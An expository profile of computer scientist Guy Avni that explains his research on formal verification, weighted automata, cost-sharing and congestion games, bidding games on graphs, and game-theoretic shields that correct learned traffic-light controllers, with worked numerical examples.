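# Guy Avni: from a doctorate in formal verification to the University of Haifa

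## Doctoral study at the Hebrew University and the methods behind his work

Guy Avni is an Israeli computer scientist who works on game theory and on formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical reasoning to check whether systems behave as they should. According to his homepage, he did his doctorate with Orna Kupferman at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, then held a postdoctoral position with Thomas Henzinger at IST Austria, a research institute near Vienna, and is now an associate professor of computer science at the University of Haifa.

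### Verification, automata and games

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. A proof covers every way the system can run, whereas testing tries only some of them. In *Bidding Games on Graphs*, a talk on joint work with Avni, Sadhukhan (2024) used the example of a lift whose door must open exactly when the lift is at the right floor, and which must stop when someone calls an emergency. Verification checks a finished lift controller against these requirements, while synthesis constructs a controller automatically from the requirements alone, so that it is correct by design. The difficulty is that the controller must meet its requirements whatever buttons the passengers press.

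That makes synthesis a contest between the controller and its surroundings. Researchers model it as a graph game, in which players move a token along the edges of a graph and the token's path decides the result. In a simple example, the graph has four vertices in a row, s, a, b and t. Player 1 wants the token to reach t, and Player 2 wants it to reach s. Player 2 controls a, so she chooses the next move whenever the token is there, and Player 1 controls b. Player 2 therefore wins if the token starts at a, by moving it to s, and Player 1 wins if it starts at b, by moving it to t.

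If the two are swapped, Player 1 moves the token right from a to b, Player 2 moves it back to a, and this repeats for ever. Neither player reaches a target, so the rules must specify in advance who wins an endless play. Lifts and operating systems also run without a natural end, so requirements in this field often concern infinite paths. Such a requirement, for example "visit this place again and again", is an omega-regular objective if a finite automaton can express it.

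A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of events, changes state at each one, and then accepts or rejects the sequence. An automaton can describe a requirement, by accepting the permitted sequences, or a system, by accepting the sequences the system can produce. A weighted automaton gives each sequence a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. Each step has a weight, and the weights along a run are added up. If the machine can process the same sequence in several ways, the number is the lowest total, or in some applications the highest. Researchers can use weights to measure how well a lift serves its passengers, as well as to check whether it serves them.

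In the game on the row of four vertices, one player's gain is the other's loss. When several players have separate aims, it often makes little sense to ask who wins, so game theorists ask instead whether an outcome is stable. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

Avni's later work also uses models that involve chance. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. For example, a single player might push the token along the same row, where each push to the right succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the token one step left. She reaches t with probability about 0.99 from b and about 0.89 from a, since one failure at a ends the game at s. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, a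 program finds a policy by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards and usually without access to the probabilities. The resulting policy can be very good, but it comes without a proof.

### From master's student to doctor

Avni stayed on with Kupferman for his doctorate after his master's studies. In his doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Formal Methods Meets Algorithmic Game Theory*, Avni (2016) recalled her promise that the road to a doctorate "would be fun". The title page is dated February 2016, when he submitted the thesis to the university's senate, while the Hebrew University's register of research students lists 2017 as the year he graduated.

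His first paper, from 2011, grew out of his master's thesis and concerned trigger querying, a problem Kupferman and Lustig had introduced in *What Triggers a Behavior?* Given a system and a behaviour, the task is to find every scenario after which the behaviour must follow. For instance, a hardware engineer might want to know which sequences of events make an eventual error signal inevitable. This is difficult for real systems because they have enormous numbers of states, and the answer grows in proportion to the system. The journal version, *An abstraction-refinement framework for trigger querying* (Avni and Kupferman, 2014), therefore uses an abstraction, a smaller model that leaves out some of the detail. The abstraction yields one set of scenarios that contains only true triggers but may miss some, and another that contains every true trigger but may include false ones. Refining the abstraction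 narrows the gap between the two sets.

Verification is harder with weighted automata. With ordinary automata, verifying a system means checking whether the requirement's automaton accepts every sequence that the system's automaton accepts. A computer can always solve this containment problem, though sometimes very slowly. With weighted automata, one must also check that the system's automaton never gives a sequence a higher number than the requirement's automaton does, and no algorithm can do this for every pair of them.

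Avni and Kupferman proposed a way around this in 2012. They checked simulation instead of containment. Simulation is a stricter relation that compares the two machines step by step. It implies containment, and an algorithm can decide it. They combined it with abstraction, replacing the system's automaton with a smaller one whose values are too high and the requirement's with a smaller one whose values are too low. If containment holds for these, it holds for the originals. Swapping the two errors gives a test that can show that containment fails. If both tests are inconclusive, the method refines the abstractions and tries again, but it isn't guaranteed to reach an answer.

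The pair also found that abstracting an automaton by merging its states can destroy its determinism, the property that each event leads to a single next state. Many algorithms need this property. In a 2013 article, they gave a family of deterministic automata for which abstracting and then restoring determinism produces an automaton exponentially larger than the original.

In *Automatic generation of quality specifications*, Almagor, Avni and Kupferman (2013) added numerical scores to requirements. Their logic scores each behaviour between 0 and 1, and a designer can mark some ways of meeting a requirement as worth less than others. For the requirement that a grant follows every request, a behaviour scores 1 if each grant comes at the next step, one half if some grants come later, and 0 if some request never gets one. Shaull Almagor, who shared an office with Avni, became a regular co-author.

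In a 2015 paper, Avni and Kupferman studied randomness in weighted automata. An online algorithm has to answer each request before it sees the next one, and the usual measure of its quality is the worst ratio between its cost and the cost of an ideal algorithm that knows all the requests in advance. Earlier work had modelled such problems as weighted automata whose free choices represent the ideal algorithm's foresight. Avni and Kupferman asked whether coin tosses could replace those choices while keeping the expected cost of every request sequence within a given factor of its original cost. No algorithm can decide this in general, but for automata shaped like trees, one can efficiently compute the best possible factor.

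### Players who share a network

Avni came to game theory partly by accident. He sent Kupferman some work that he thought was connected to their research. She replied that it was not, but that it might be relevant to her work with Tami Tamir, an expert in algorithmic game theory at the Interdisciplinary Center in Herzliya, and asked him to join them. Algorithmic game theory uses the tools of computer science to study games, including how hard it is to find a stable outcome and how much worse off the group is when each player acts selfishly. The organisers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, ranked the overlap of computing and game theory among the most striking growth areas of the previous two decades.

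The thesis applies ideas from formal methods to game theory and ideas from game theory to formal methods. The main idea it brings to game theory is the rich requirement. In a classical network-formation game, each player picks a path from her source to her target, each edge has a price, and the players who use an edge split its price evenly. *Network-formation games with regular objectives* (Avni, Kupferman and Tamir, 2016; first version 2014) adds labels to the edges and lets each player require a path whose sequence of labels is accepted by a finite automaton. A user of a communication network can then require that one provider operates every link on her route, and a delivery company can require several visits to the same place.

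A player with such a demand may have to cross the same edge more than once, so an even split no longer seems fair. The new rule divides the price in proportion to use:

player's share = (her uses of the edge ÷ all players' uses of the edge) × price of the edge.

If an edge costs 6 and one player uses it twice and another once, the first pays 4 and the second pays 2. Most of what researchers knew about the classical game no longer holds under this seemingly modest change.

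The classical game always has a Nash equilibrium, and players who take turns switching to cheaper paths must eventually stop switching. Under the new rule they may never stop. The thesis gives a two-player example in which every edge costs 1 and each player only has to walk a given number of steps, 30,000 for Player 1 and 300 for Player 2. The network has a loop of four edges through the start. A second loop, of three edges, branches off at a junction three steps along the first. A player can circle the large loop, or walk the three edges to the junction once and then circle the small loop. The payments for these lengths are as follows.

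| Where the players circle | Player 1 pays | Player 2 pays | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the large loop | 3.96 | 0.04 | Player 1 leaves for the small loop |
| Player 1 small, Player 2 large | 3.04 | 3.96 | Player 2 follows |
| Both on the small loop | 4.47 | 1.53 | Player 1 goes back |
| Player 1 large, Player 2 small | 4.00 | 3.00 | Player 2 goes back |

The fourth row leads back to the first, and the sequence repeats. Player 1's path is so long that she pays for nearly all of any loop the two share, so she wants to use a different loop from Player 2, while Player 2 wants to share hers and pay almost nothing. Mixing the two loops does not help Player 1 either, so the game has no equilibrium.

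Where equilibria exist, their total cost can exceed the optimum, the lowest total cost that a central planner could arrange. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the optimum, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In both the classical game and the new one, the price of anarchy can equal the number of players. The price of stability grows only logarithmically with the number of players in the classical game, but under proportional sharing it can be as high as the number of players. For 100 players, that is roughly 5 compared with 100.

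The proof sets up the same kind of chase and adds a second route. It uses three players, one of whom has a far longer walk than the others. On one side of the start are a loop of 101 edges and, branching off it, a loop of 100 edges, and the players chase each other between the two as before. On the other side, a path of 300 edges ends in a loop of one edge. The planner would put everyone on the loop of 101, but the player with the longest walk pays for almost all of it and would move to the loop of 100. The others would follow, and she would then turn back. The players have no reason to move only when they all take the long path, at a total cost of 301, nearly three times the optimum. Longer loops bring the ratio as close to three as one likes.

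A game may have no equilibrium even when all the players have identical demands. They could split the cheapest solution equally, but under proportional sharing one of them may do better with a route that uses the most expensive edges only a few times and leaves the others to pay for them.

The computational problems are also harder. In the classical game, a player can easily find her best reply to the others by computing a shortest path. In the new game, this problem is NP-complete, so no fast method is known. Deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium is Sigma-2-P-complete, which puts it one level higher in complexity. Deciding this would require guessing an outcome and then solving an NP-complete problem for each player to confirm that the outcome is stable. Avni and colleagues did find a family of simple networks in which the optimum is an equilibrium, but only under fairly strict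 conditions on the shape of the loops.

### Congestion and shared component libraries

The results are better for congestion games, where the price of each use of a resource grows with the number of uses, as travel time on a road grows with traffic. Avni, Kupferman and Tamir (2015) allowed players to use a resource repeatedly in *Congestion Games with Multisets of Resources and Applications in Synthesis*, and showed that the result depends on how steeply the price rises.

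Their small example has two players and three resources, a, b and c. Each player must choose two uses of a and one of b, two of b and one of c, or two of c and one of a. If each use costs the square of the resource's total load, no pair of choices is stable. When the first player chooses a, a, b and the second b, b, c, they pay 17 and 19. The second can switch to c, c, a, which lowers her cost to 17 and raises the first player's to 19, so the first then has a reason to switch. If both choose the same combination, each pays 36. If each use instead costs the load itself, every pair of different combinations is an equilibrium, because each player pays 7 and switching would either leave that cost unchanged or, if she copied the other player, raise it to 10.

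More generally, an equilibrium always exists if every price is affine, meaning a fixed amount plus a constant times the load. The proof uses a quantity called a potential. Whenever a player changes her strategy to lower her cost, the potential falls by exactly the amount she saves, so improvements must eventually run out. The worst equilibrium costs at most about 2.618 times the optimum (one plus the golden ratio), however many players there are. The best equilibrium costs less than twice the optimum. A family of examples shows that it can cost more than 1.631 times the optimum, but the thesis left the exact limit open.

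The work that instead applies game theory to formal methods starts from a practical objection to synthesis, which is that engineers rarely build a system from scratch. They assemble it from existing parts, as the designer of a web browser reuses existing code for network connections. Yoad Lustig and Moshe Vardi had already formalised synthesis from a library of components, in which a design specifies which component takes over when another finishes. That choice depends only on the exit through which the component finishes, not on its inner workings.

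Avni and Kupferman assigned costs to the components. For a closed system, which takes no input from its surroundings, finding a correct design takes polynomial time, and finding the cheapest correct design is NP-complete. For an open system, which must handle every possible input, the first problem is complete for exponential time and the second for nondeterministic exponential time. The cheapest open design can also be exponentially larger than other correct ones.

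Then they let several designers draw on the same library. Designers who use the same component share its price if it has to be bought, or slow one another down if it is a processor. Each designer wants a correct system at the lowest cost to herself, and her costs depend on what the others build, so the designers are playing a game of the kind described above, with components in place of edges. Both the bad and the good results carry over. Deciding whether a stable set of designs exists is again Sigma-2-P-complete, but with affine congestion costs one always exists, and the best one costs at most twice the optimum. This is perhaps the most natural transfer in the thesis, since the repeated resources were made to model a designer's need to use a part several times.

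In the last chapter, players no longer commit to everything at once. A driver picks one road at each junction and can see what others have done. A Nash equilibrium may then rest on an empty threat. Suppose that using resource a costs an amount equal to its load, using resource b costs 1.5 times its load, and Player 1 chooses first. Player 2 announces that she will take a no matter what. Player 1 then does best to take b and pay 1.5, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if Player 1 took a, Player 2 would pay 2 for carrying out her threat and only 1.5 for taking b. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because its strategies must form an equilibrium from every position the game could reach.

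When players choose strictly one after another, a subgame perfect equilibrium always exists. When some choose at the same time, there may be none, and deciding whether there is one is PSPACE-complete. Congestion games are more stable than cost-sharing games when played in one shot. But when the games are played in stages and each player needs a single resource, cost-sharing games always have a subgame perfect equilibrium, while congestion games sometimes have none. Avni calls this reversal surprising in his thesis.

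In *Repairing Multi-Player Games*, Almagor, Avni and Kupferman (2015) considered graph games in which several players move a token at the same time, each with her own omega-regular objective. They asked how a designer can best change the objectives so that the game has a Nash equilibrium. Each change has a cost, and the designer earns a reward that depends on whose objectives the equilibrium satisfies. The paper is one of four conference papers from 2015 in the University of Haifa's list of Avni's publications. Another, with Tamir, dealt with jobs that share the cost of switching on machines.

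Avni described each contributor's role in a letter at the front of the thesis. He was the principal researcher in all four chapters. Kupferman co-authored all of them and was his only co-author on the chapter about component libraries. Tamir joined them for the chapters on network formation and congestion, and guided Avni in algorithmic game theory. Henzinger, whom Avni described as an expert in multi-agent games, helped guide the chapter on games played in stages. Avni next joined Henzinger's group in Austria.

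## Postdoctoral years at IST Austria: games in which players bid to move

Avni spent about four years, starting in 2016, as a postdoctoral researcher in Henzinger's group at IST Austria. At first he continued older work, including the games played in stages from his thesis and, with Kupferman and Guha, network games with clocks. The institute also lists two papers from 2016 and 2017 on switched networks with faulty links, one about constructing message schedules and one about scoring ways of forwarding messages. His main subject, which was new to him, was graph games in which the players bid for the right to move the token.

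The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) supported this work with a Lise Meitner fellowship (M 2369) of 153,340 euros from February 2018 to January 2020. Avni called the project *Formal Methods meets Algorithmic Game Theory*, almost the title of his thesis. The thesis had connected formal methods with network games, and he wrote in the proposal that he knew of no other attempt to bridge the two fields. He now planned to add a connection with auction theory, study many kinds of graph game under different bidding rules, and apply them to computer systems in which several processes compete for a processor. Each process would bid for its next turn, and the size of its bids would indicate how urgently it needed to run. ISTA's page on the project lists eleven publications, seven of them on bidding games and one on shields for learned controllers.

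### Richman games

In the earlier example of four vertices in a row, s, a, b and t, Player 2 controlled a and Player 1 controlled b, but in a bidding game nobody controls a vertex. Each player starts with a budget, and in every turn both bid at the same time, up to the money they have left. The higher bidder pays her bid and moves the token along an edge of her choice. Under Richman bidding she pays the other player, while under poorman bidding she pays the bank, so the money leaves the game. Money left over at the end is worth nothing to either player.

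David Richman suggested such games in the late 1980s. Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues (1996) worked out the theory in *Richman Games*, which they dedicated to his memory. They proved that every vertex of a finite graph has a threshold budget. A player whose share of the money is above it can force a win, and if her share is below it, her opponent can. Even on a graph with cycles, there is no middle range of budgets in which play could go on for ever.

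The thresholds follow an averaging rule. Let the total money be 1, and take Player 1, who wants to reach t. Her threshold is 0 at t, where she has already won, and 1 at s, where no amount of money helps her. At any other vertex, it is the average of the lowest and highest thresholds one move away. For the row, this gives two equations:

threshold at a = (1 + threshold at b) ÷ 2

threshold at b = (threshold at a + 0) ÷ 2

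The thresholds are 2/3 at a and 1/3 at b. She should bid half the difference between the neighbours' thresholds, which is (1 − 1/3) ÷ 2 = 1/3 at a and (2/3 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1/3 at b.

Suppose the token is at a and Player 1 has 0.68, slightly more than 2/3. She bids 1/3. Player 2 has only 0.32, so Player 1 wins and moves the token to b, with about 0.347 left. There she bids all of it. If she wins again, the token reaches t. To stop her, Player 2 must pay her at least 0.347 and move the token back to a, where Player 1 now has at least 0.693. Her surplus over 2/3 has doubled. After two more such rounds, she has more than 0.75 at a and can win two biddings in a row. She bids 0.25, which Player 2 cannot match, and still has more than half the money at b. This strategy works even if Player 1 announces her bids in advance and concedes every tie.

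The same numbers arise in a random-turn game, which has no money; the players toss a coin each turn to decide who moves. With a fair coin, Player 1's chance of reaching t from a is half her chance from b, because she loses if the token goes to s. Her chance from b is 1/2 plus half her chance from a. The chances are therefore 1/3 from a and 2/3 from b, which are 1 minus the thresholds. Lazarus and colleagues proved that this relation holds for Richman bidding on every finite graph.

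It fails for poorman bidding. On the same row, the poorman thresholds are (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 at a and about 0.382 at b. These numbers are irrational, but the winning chances in a fair-coin game on a finite graph are always rational. Avni and Henzinger therefore thought it unlikely, in *A Survey of Bidding Games on Graphs* (2020), that poorman games of this kind have any counterpart among random-turn games.

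### Play without an end

The theory from the 1990s covered games that end when the token reaches a target. In *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games*, Avni, Henzinger and Chonev (2017) studied games that go on forever, like those that researchers use for synthesis. They began with parity games, a standard form for omega-regular objectives. Each vertex has a whole number, and Player 1 wins if the largest number on the vertices that the token visits infinitely often is odd.

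Parity games are usually much harder to solve than games with a target, but with Richman bidding they are no harder. On a strongly connected graph, where the token can get from any vertex to any other, Player 1 wins with any budget above zero if the largest number on the graph is odd, and Player 2 does if it is even. For example, if s in the row is no longer a target and has a single edge leading back to a, then no vertex has threshold 1. The only solution to the averaging equations is then 0 at every vertex, so Player 1 can force a visit to t with any positive sum. To force infinitely many visits, she divides her budget into a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and uses one part for each visit.

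Other graphs contain strongly connected regions that the token cannot leave. One player is certain to win in each region, so each player bids to steer the token into a region where she wins, which is an ordinary Richman game. The result does not guarantee a prompt response from a system, because under mild assumptions the losing player can still force arbitrarily long gaps between visits, however little money she has.

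For mean payoff, the outcome depends on who receives the money. Avni and Henzinger illustrated this in their survey with two advertisers who compete each day for the only advertising slot on a website. The graph has two vertices, worth 1 and 0, and the token can stay at either vertex or cross to the other. Max, who wants a high average, always moves to the vertex worth 1, while Min always moves to the vertex worth 0. The mean payoff is the share of days on which Max's advertisement appears.

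Under Richman bidding the value of this game is 1/2, whatever the initial budgets. Suppose Min has only 0.015 of the money and Max has won one day more than she has. She bids 0.01 every day. If she wins, Max's lead falls by one and she is 0.01 poorer. If she loses, the lead grows by one and Max pays her at least 0.01. So at a lead of k days, she always has more than k hundredths of all the money. She cannot have more than the total, so the lead never reaches 100 days, and a lead below 100 makes no difference to the average over an endless play. If the lead falls to zero, she bids nothing until Max is ahead again, then starts afresh with a smaller bid. (Strictly, the payoff is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, so it is enough for Min that the lead keeps coming back to zero.) Max can get as close to 1/2 as he likes by always bidding the same small fraction of his current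 budget, a strategy due to Ismaël Jecker.

Under poorman bidding, the value is Max's share of the initial money. Avni, Henzinger and Ibsen-Jensen (2018) proved this in *Infinite-Duration Poorman-Bidding Games* and gave Min a simple strategy of copying Max's bids. Suppose she starts with twice as much money as Max and wins ties. Whenever Max wins, she writes his bid down twice. She always bids the largest number on her list and crosses it off when she wins. She can afford this because she starts with enough money to cover both copies of each bid. Max can keep a number on the list only by outbidding it, and he never recovers what he pays, so the list must eventually empty. By then Min has won at least twice as many days as Max, so Max gets at most 1/3.

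The same contrast appears on every strongly connected graph. With Richman bidding, the value equals that of a random-turn game with a fair coin, while with poorman bidding the coin picks Max with a probability equal to his initial share of the money. Avni and his co-authors found the poorman result especially surprising because games with a target are usually simpler, yet no such link is known for them.

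In *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games*, Avni, Henzinger and Žikelić (2019) filled in the range between the two rules. Under taxman bidding, the winner pays a fixed portion τ of her bid to the other player and the rest to the bank. If Max starts with a share r of the money, the matching coin is:

probability of picking Max = (r + τ × (1 − r)) ÷ (1 + τ)

With τ = 1 this is 1/2, as in Richman bidding, and with τ = 0 it is r, as in poorman bidding. If Max has three quarters of the money and τ is 0.2, it is 2/3. The initial budgets matter whenever any part of the bid goes to the bank, which is every case except Richman bidding.

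The random-turn game gives the best payoff a player can guarantee, but not the bids that achieve it, and finding those bids was the hard part of the proofs. Every turn matters equally in the two-vertex game, but on a larger graph some moves matter more. Avni, Henzinger and Žikelić therefore gave each vertex a "strength", computed from the difference between how Max's best move and Min's best move affect the later total. Max's bid is proportional to the strength of the current vertex, scaled so that changes in his budget keep pace with the numbers he collects. This construction covers all three rules and is simpler than the earlier one for Richman bidding.

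In 2019, Avni, Henzinger, Ibsen-Jensen and Petr Novotný also extended bidding games to Markov decision processes, where the winner of each bidding chooses the action.

### All-pay bidding and whole coins

In lobbying or a patent race, the losers do not get their effort back. All-pay bidding models this by making both players pay their bids, usually to the bank. Avni, Ibsen-Jensen and Tkadlec solved the simplest interesting case, open since 1999, in *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs* (2019). In this case, Player 1 must win two biddings in a row, and Player 2 has a budget of 1. If only the winner paid the bank, Player 1 would need a budget above 2 to guarantee a win. Under all-pay bidding, Player 1 still wins with a budget above 2 and loses with one below 1, but between 1 and 2 both players have to randomise.

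For example, suppose Player 1 has 1.6, Player 2 has 1, and Player 1 wins ties. Player 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to bid 0.6 or 1, which leaves her with 1 or 0.6 for the second bidding. If Player 2 first bids 0, she keeps her whole budget and loses the second bidding only if Player 1 also has 1 left. If Player 2 instead bids slightly more than 0.6, she beats a bid of 0.6, but against a bid of 1 she loses and has less than 0.4 left, so she loses the second bidding too. Either way, Player 1 wins half the time, which is the best she can do. As Player 1's budget falls from 2 towards 1, her chance of winning drops in steps, from 1/2 to 1/3 at 1.5, then to 1/4 at 4/3, and so on.

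This pattern no longer holds after a small change. If Player 1 must win three times in a row with a budget of 1.25, her best strategy has to choose among infinitely many first bids. Avni and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that approximates the chances on any graph without cycles by restricting the bids to multiples of a small amount. They also computed the budget that guarantees a win in noughts and crosses when the winner of each bidding places the next mark. A player needs more than 51/31 (about 1.65) times her opponent's money. If only the winner of each bidding pays, she needs only slightly more than her opponent has.

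*Infinite-Duration All-Pay Bidding Games* (Avni, Jecker and Žikelić, 2020) extended the study to mean payoff. The survey gives the paper's results for the two-vertex game. The table shows what Max can guarantee, or at least approach, with three quarters of the money.

| Who pays, and to whom | Without randomising | With randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the other player | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Winner pays the bank | 3/4 | 3/4 |
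| Both pay each other | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both pay the bank | 2/3 | 5/6 |

When players pay their bids to each other, a player who randomises can do as well as if only the winner paid. When they pay the bank, Max does better if both players pay than if only the winner does, even though he then pays his own losing bids too.

In all these results, players can bid any amount, so a player with slightly more than her threshold can always add a little to avoid a tie. In bidding chess and similar games, people bid whole coins, so ties are unavoidable. In *Determinacy in Discrete-Bidding Infinite-Duration Games*, Aghajohari, Avni and Henzinger (2019) studied how the rule for breaking ties affects endless games. Determinacy means that from every position exactly one player has a winning strategy.

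Determinacy can fail if later ties depend on earlier ones. Suppose that a tie in the first bidding gives Player 2 all later ties, and that any other result gives them to Player 1. In a game where the player who wins all the later ties also wins the play, Player 2 wants to match Player 1's first bid and Player 1 wants to avoid a match. Whoever fixes her bid first loses, so neither has a winning strategy. Determinacy can fail even when the players take turns at winning ties. The three proved that it holds for all omega-regular objectives if the rule ignores whether earlier biddings were ties. It also holds if one player has an advantage that she can use to win a tie but must then hand over to her opponent. They also proved determinacy for games with a target in which a coin toss settles each tie.

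In 2020, Avni and Henzinger considered bidding games relatively well understood when bids can be any size, but far from fully understood when bids must be whole coins. They did not know whether a fast algorithm exists for finding Richman thresholds, and they knew of no work on bidding games with more than two players. In Haifa, Avni took up some of the questions about whole coins. The two have since written a chapter of about forty pages, *Bidding Games* (2026), for *Games on Graphs* (2026), a Cambridge University Press volume edited by Nathanaël Fijalkow. The volume is for beginning graduate students and more advanced readers, and Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023) had already posted a free version under the same title. Ibsen-Jensen and Novotný are among its 25 authors.

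## Shields for learned controllers, 2019 to 2020

While working on bidding games, Avni also applied game theory to machine learning. He worked with Henzinger and Krishnendu Chatterjee at IST Austria, and with Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and Stefan Pranger of Graz University of Technology. The Meitner fellowship helped fund the work, and their paper appeared at the Computer-Aided Verification conference (CAV) in New York in July 2019.

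*Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games* (Avni, Bloem and four colleagues, 2019) begins with the weaknesses of learned controllers, programs that learn from data how to issue commands to a physical or simulated system. Such a controller may do well on average, but it is hard to tell from its neural network what it will do in the worst case. A controller trained on evenly spread traffic may do badly at rush hour. Adding a feature, such as priority for buses, means retraining the controller and can have unexpected side effects. Researchers had tried to verify the networks or to build guarantees into the training. Avni and his colleagues thought the first approach scaled poorly, the second was intricate, and both required specialist knowledge.

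They used a shield instead, a small component that reads each of the controller's commands and can replace it before it takes effect.

### From safety rules to scores

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues had already introduced shields to enforce safety rules in hardware in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). One example was the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, and both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The full controller may also respond to pedestrians, other junctions and the weather, which can make it too complex to verify. The shield enforces only the few critical rules and changes a command only when it has to. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield either gives the learning program a list of safe actions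 or corrects its unsafe choices, so it also works during training.

A safety rule determines when the shield must step in. The decision is much harder when the aim is to keep queues short, because a single poor choice of traffic light does little harm, and a shield that corrected every such choice would in effect replace the controller. The new idea in 2019 was to give numerical scores to both the system's behaviour and the shield's interference. The scores come from weighted automata, which Avni had studied for his doctorate, so they can depend on earlier events. For instance, a designer can set a penalty of 1 for changing a command and 2 for each further change in a row.

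### A game between controller and shield

The first step is to model the system as a small Markov decision process. For a junction of four roads, each state records how many cars are waiting to the north, east, south and west, up to a fixed maximum. A green light for north and south lets one car leave each of those two queues. Then each of the four queues gains a car with probability 1/2, so there are 16 equally likely combinations of arrivals.

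The second step is to treat the controller as an adversary. The shield has no knowledge of how the controller works, so the method assumes that the controller always issues the commands that are worst for the shield. In each round of the resulting game, the controller chooses a command, the shield keeps or replaces it, and chance determines which cars arrive. The cost of a round is

cost = λ × Int + (1 − λ) × Beh

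where Int is the charge for interference, Beh is the charge for bad behaviour, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A designer who trusts the controller sets λ high, which makes interference expensive. The best shield is the one with the lowest expected long-run average cost against the worst controller.

Suppose Beh is the difference between the numbers of cars waiting on the north–south and east–west roads, and Int is 1 if the shield changes the command and 0 otherwise. Let the queues to the north, east, south and west be 3, 1, 2 and 1, and let λ be 0.4. Five cars are waiting on the north–south road and two on the east–west road, so Beh is 3. The penalty for the round is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if the shield does nothing and 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 if it intervenes. Intervening can therefore help only through its effect on later states.

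If the controller has chosen green for east–west, that light would clear both of those queues and leave five cars on the other road. New arrivals are equally likely on both roads, so the expected imbalance in the next round is 5, which gives a penalty of 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the shield gives north–south the green light instead, the queues become 2, 1, 1 and 1. The expected imbalance after the arrivals is 1.125, which gives a penalty of about 0.68. The shield's change adds a penalty of 0.4 now but lowers the next round's penalty by about 2.3.

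Solving the game extends this calculation to infinitely many steps. In these games, the shield's best choice depends only on the current state, including the states of the two automata, and on the controller's command. The designer can therefore store the whole shield as a table, and running it takes one look-up per command. Computing the table is harder, since no polynomial-time algorithm for such games is known. Avni and colleagues used strategy iteration, which starts with a strategy and repeatedly improves it. This can take exponentially long in the worst case but usually needs only a few rounds, and their shields took minutes to compute.

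### Tests in simulated traffic

The team tested the shields in SUMO, a traffic simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the lights in a whole road network, usually one with two junctions. They rewarded it for short queues and waiting times. Training took about an hour and a half. They then placed a copy of the same shield at each junction. With six possible values for each of four queues and two possible commands, the table had 6⁴ × 2 = 2,592 entries. It took up about 60 KB, compared with about 3 MB for the controller.

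The first experiment varied λ in traffic like that used for training, and measured the total waiting time of all cars. For most values, the shield changed well under 10% of the commands. When λ was low, it intervened more often and lengthened waiting times, because its simple rule managed traffic less well than the trained controller. From about 0.5 upwards it never intervened. At some values in between, such as 0.4, traffic flowed better than with the controller alone. The authors had not expected a gain in traffic so similar to the training traffic. The value of λ at which a shield stops intervening varies between settings, so a designer may have to find a good value by trial and error.

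The gain was larger at rush hour, when much more traffic came from the north and south than in the controller's training. Shields improved the waiting times for most values of λ below 0.7. The improvement came partly from the designers' knowledge, because they had penalized these shields more for queues on the busy road.

The shields also made the choice of training data less important. The team trained six controllers for a main road crossed by farm roads, with between 65% and 90% of the training traffic staying on the main road. Without a shield, the controller trained at 90% did better than the one trained at 65% even when the actual share was 65%. When all six used the same shield, their performance differed much less.

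In another test, a controller trained on too little variety did well for about half the simulation. Then the main road's light stayed red and traffic in the city froze. With a shield, which changed only 20 commands, traffic kept moving. The team could have built a shield to ensure that each direction eventually gets a green light, but they used the one for balancing queues. So they saw the shield prevent the freeze in a simulation, but did not prove that it would always prevent such a failure.

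Other shields gave buses priority without retraining the controller, though the rest of the traffic fared somewhat worse. Some prevented local queues when a controller managed four junctions to benefit the whole city. The results are encouraging, but they come from small simulated networks and a training procedure that the authors called simple, and a better controller might need less correction.

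### How far the guarantee reaches

The shield is provably the best one for the abstract model, which differs from the real junction. In the model, one car leaves each green queue per step, long queues all count as the same length, and arrivals follow fixed probabilities. Avni and colleagues acknowledged that the shield's score in the model guarantees nothing about the real system, because they had assumed nothing about how the two are related. Alshiekh and colleagues had required their model to allow everything the real system could do, so a safety rule that holds in the model also holds in the real system. That requirement is not enough to guarantee an average cost, which also depends on how often each thing happens.

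There were still good reasons to keep the model small. A real junction has far too many combinations of car positions and speeds for a table, and the shield was meant to add almost nothing to the controller's running time. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) later measured how quickly the computation grows with the longest queue the model can represent. They compared the 2019 game with a simpler method of their own, which describes the controller by probabilities instead of treating it as an adversary.

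| Longest queue in the model | Game against the controller | Controller described by probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cars | 1.5 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 6 cars | 14.3 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 8 cars | 377 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| 9 cars | 632 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 10 cars | no result in 900 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| 30 cars | no result | 15.5 seconds |

This speed allowed Pranger and his co-authors, including Bloem and Könighofer, to update the shield while it ran. Their program keeps estimating the probabilities from observed traffic, giving older observations less weight. It also extends the model when queues outgrow it and computes a new shield at regular intervals. In a simulation of part of Helsinki, they closed a section of highway for 5,000 time steps and put shields at six junctions. The shields adapted to the detour and cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. However,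 the method relies on the controller continuing to behave roughly as it has so far, rather than allowing for the worst case. The team left tests on controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning to future work.

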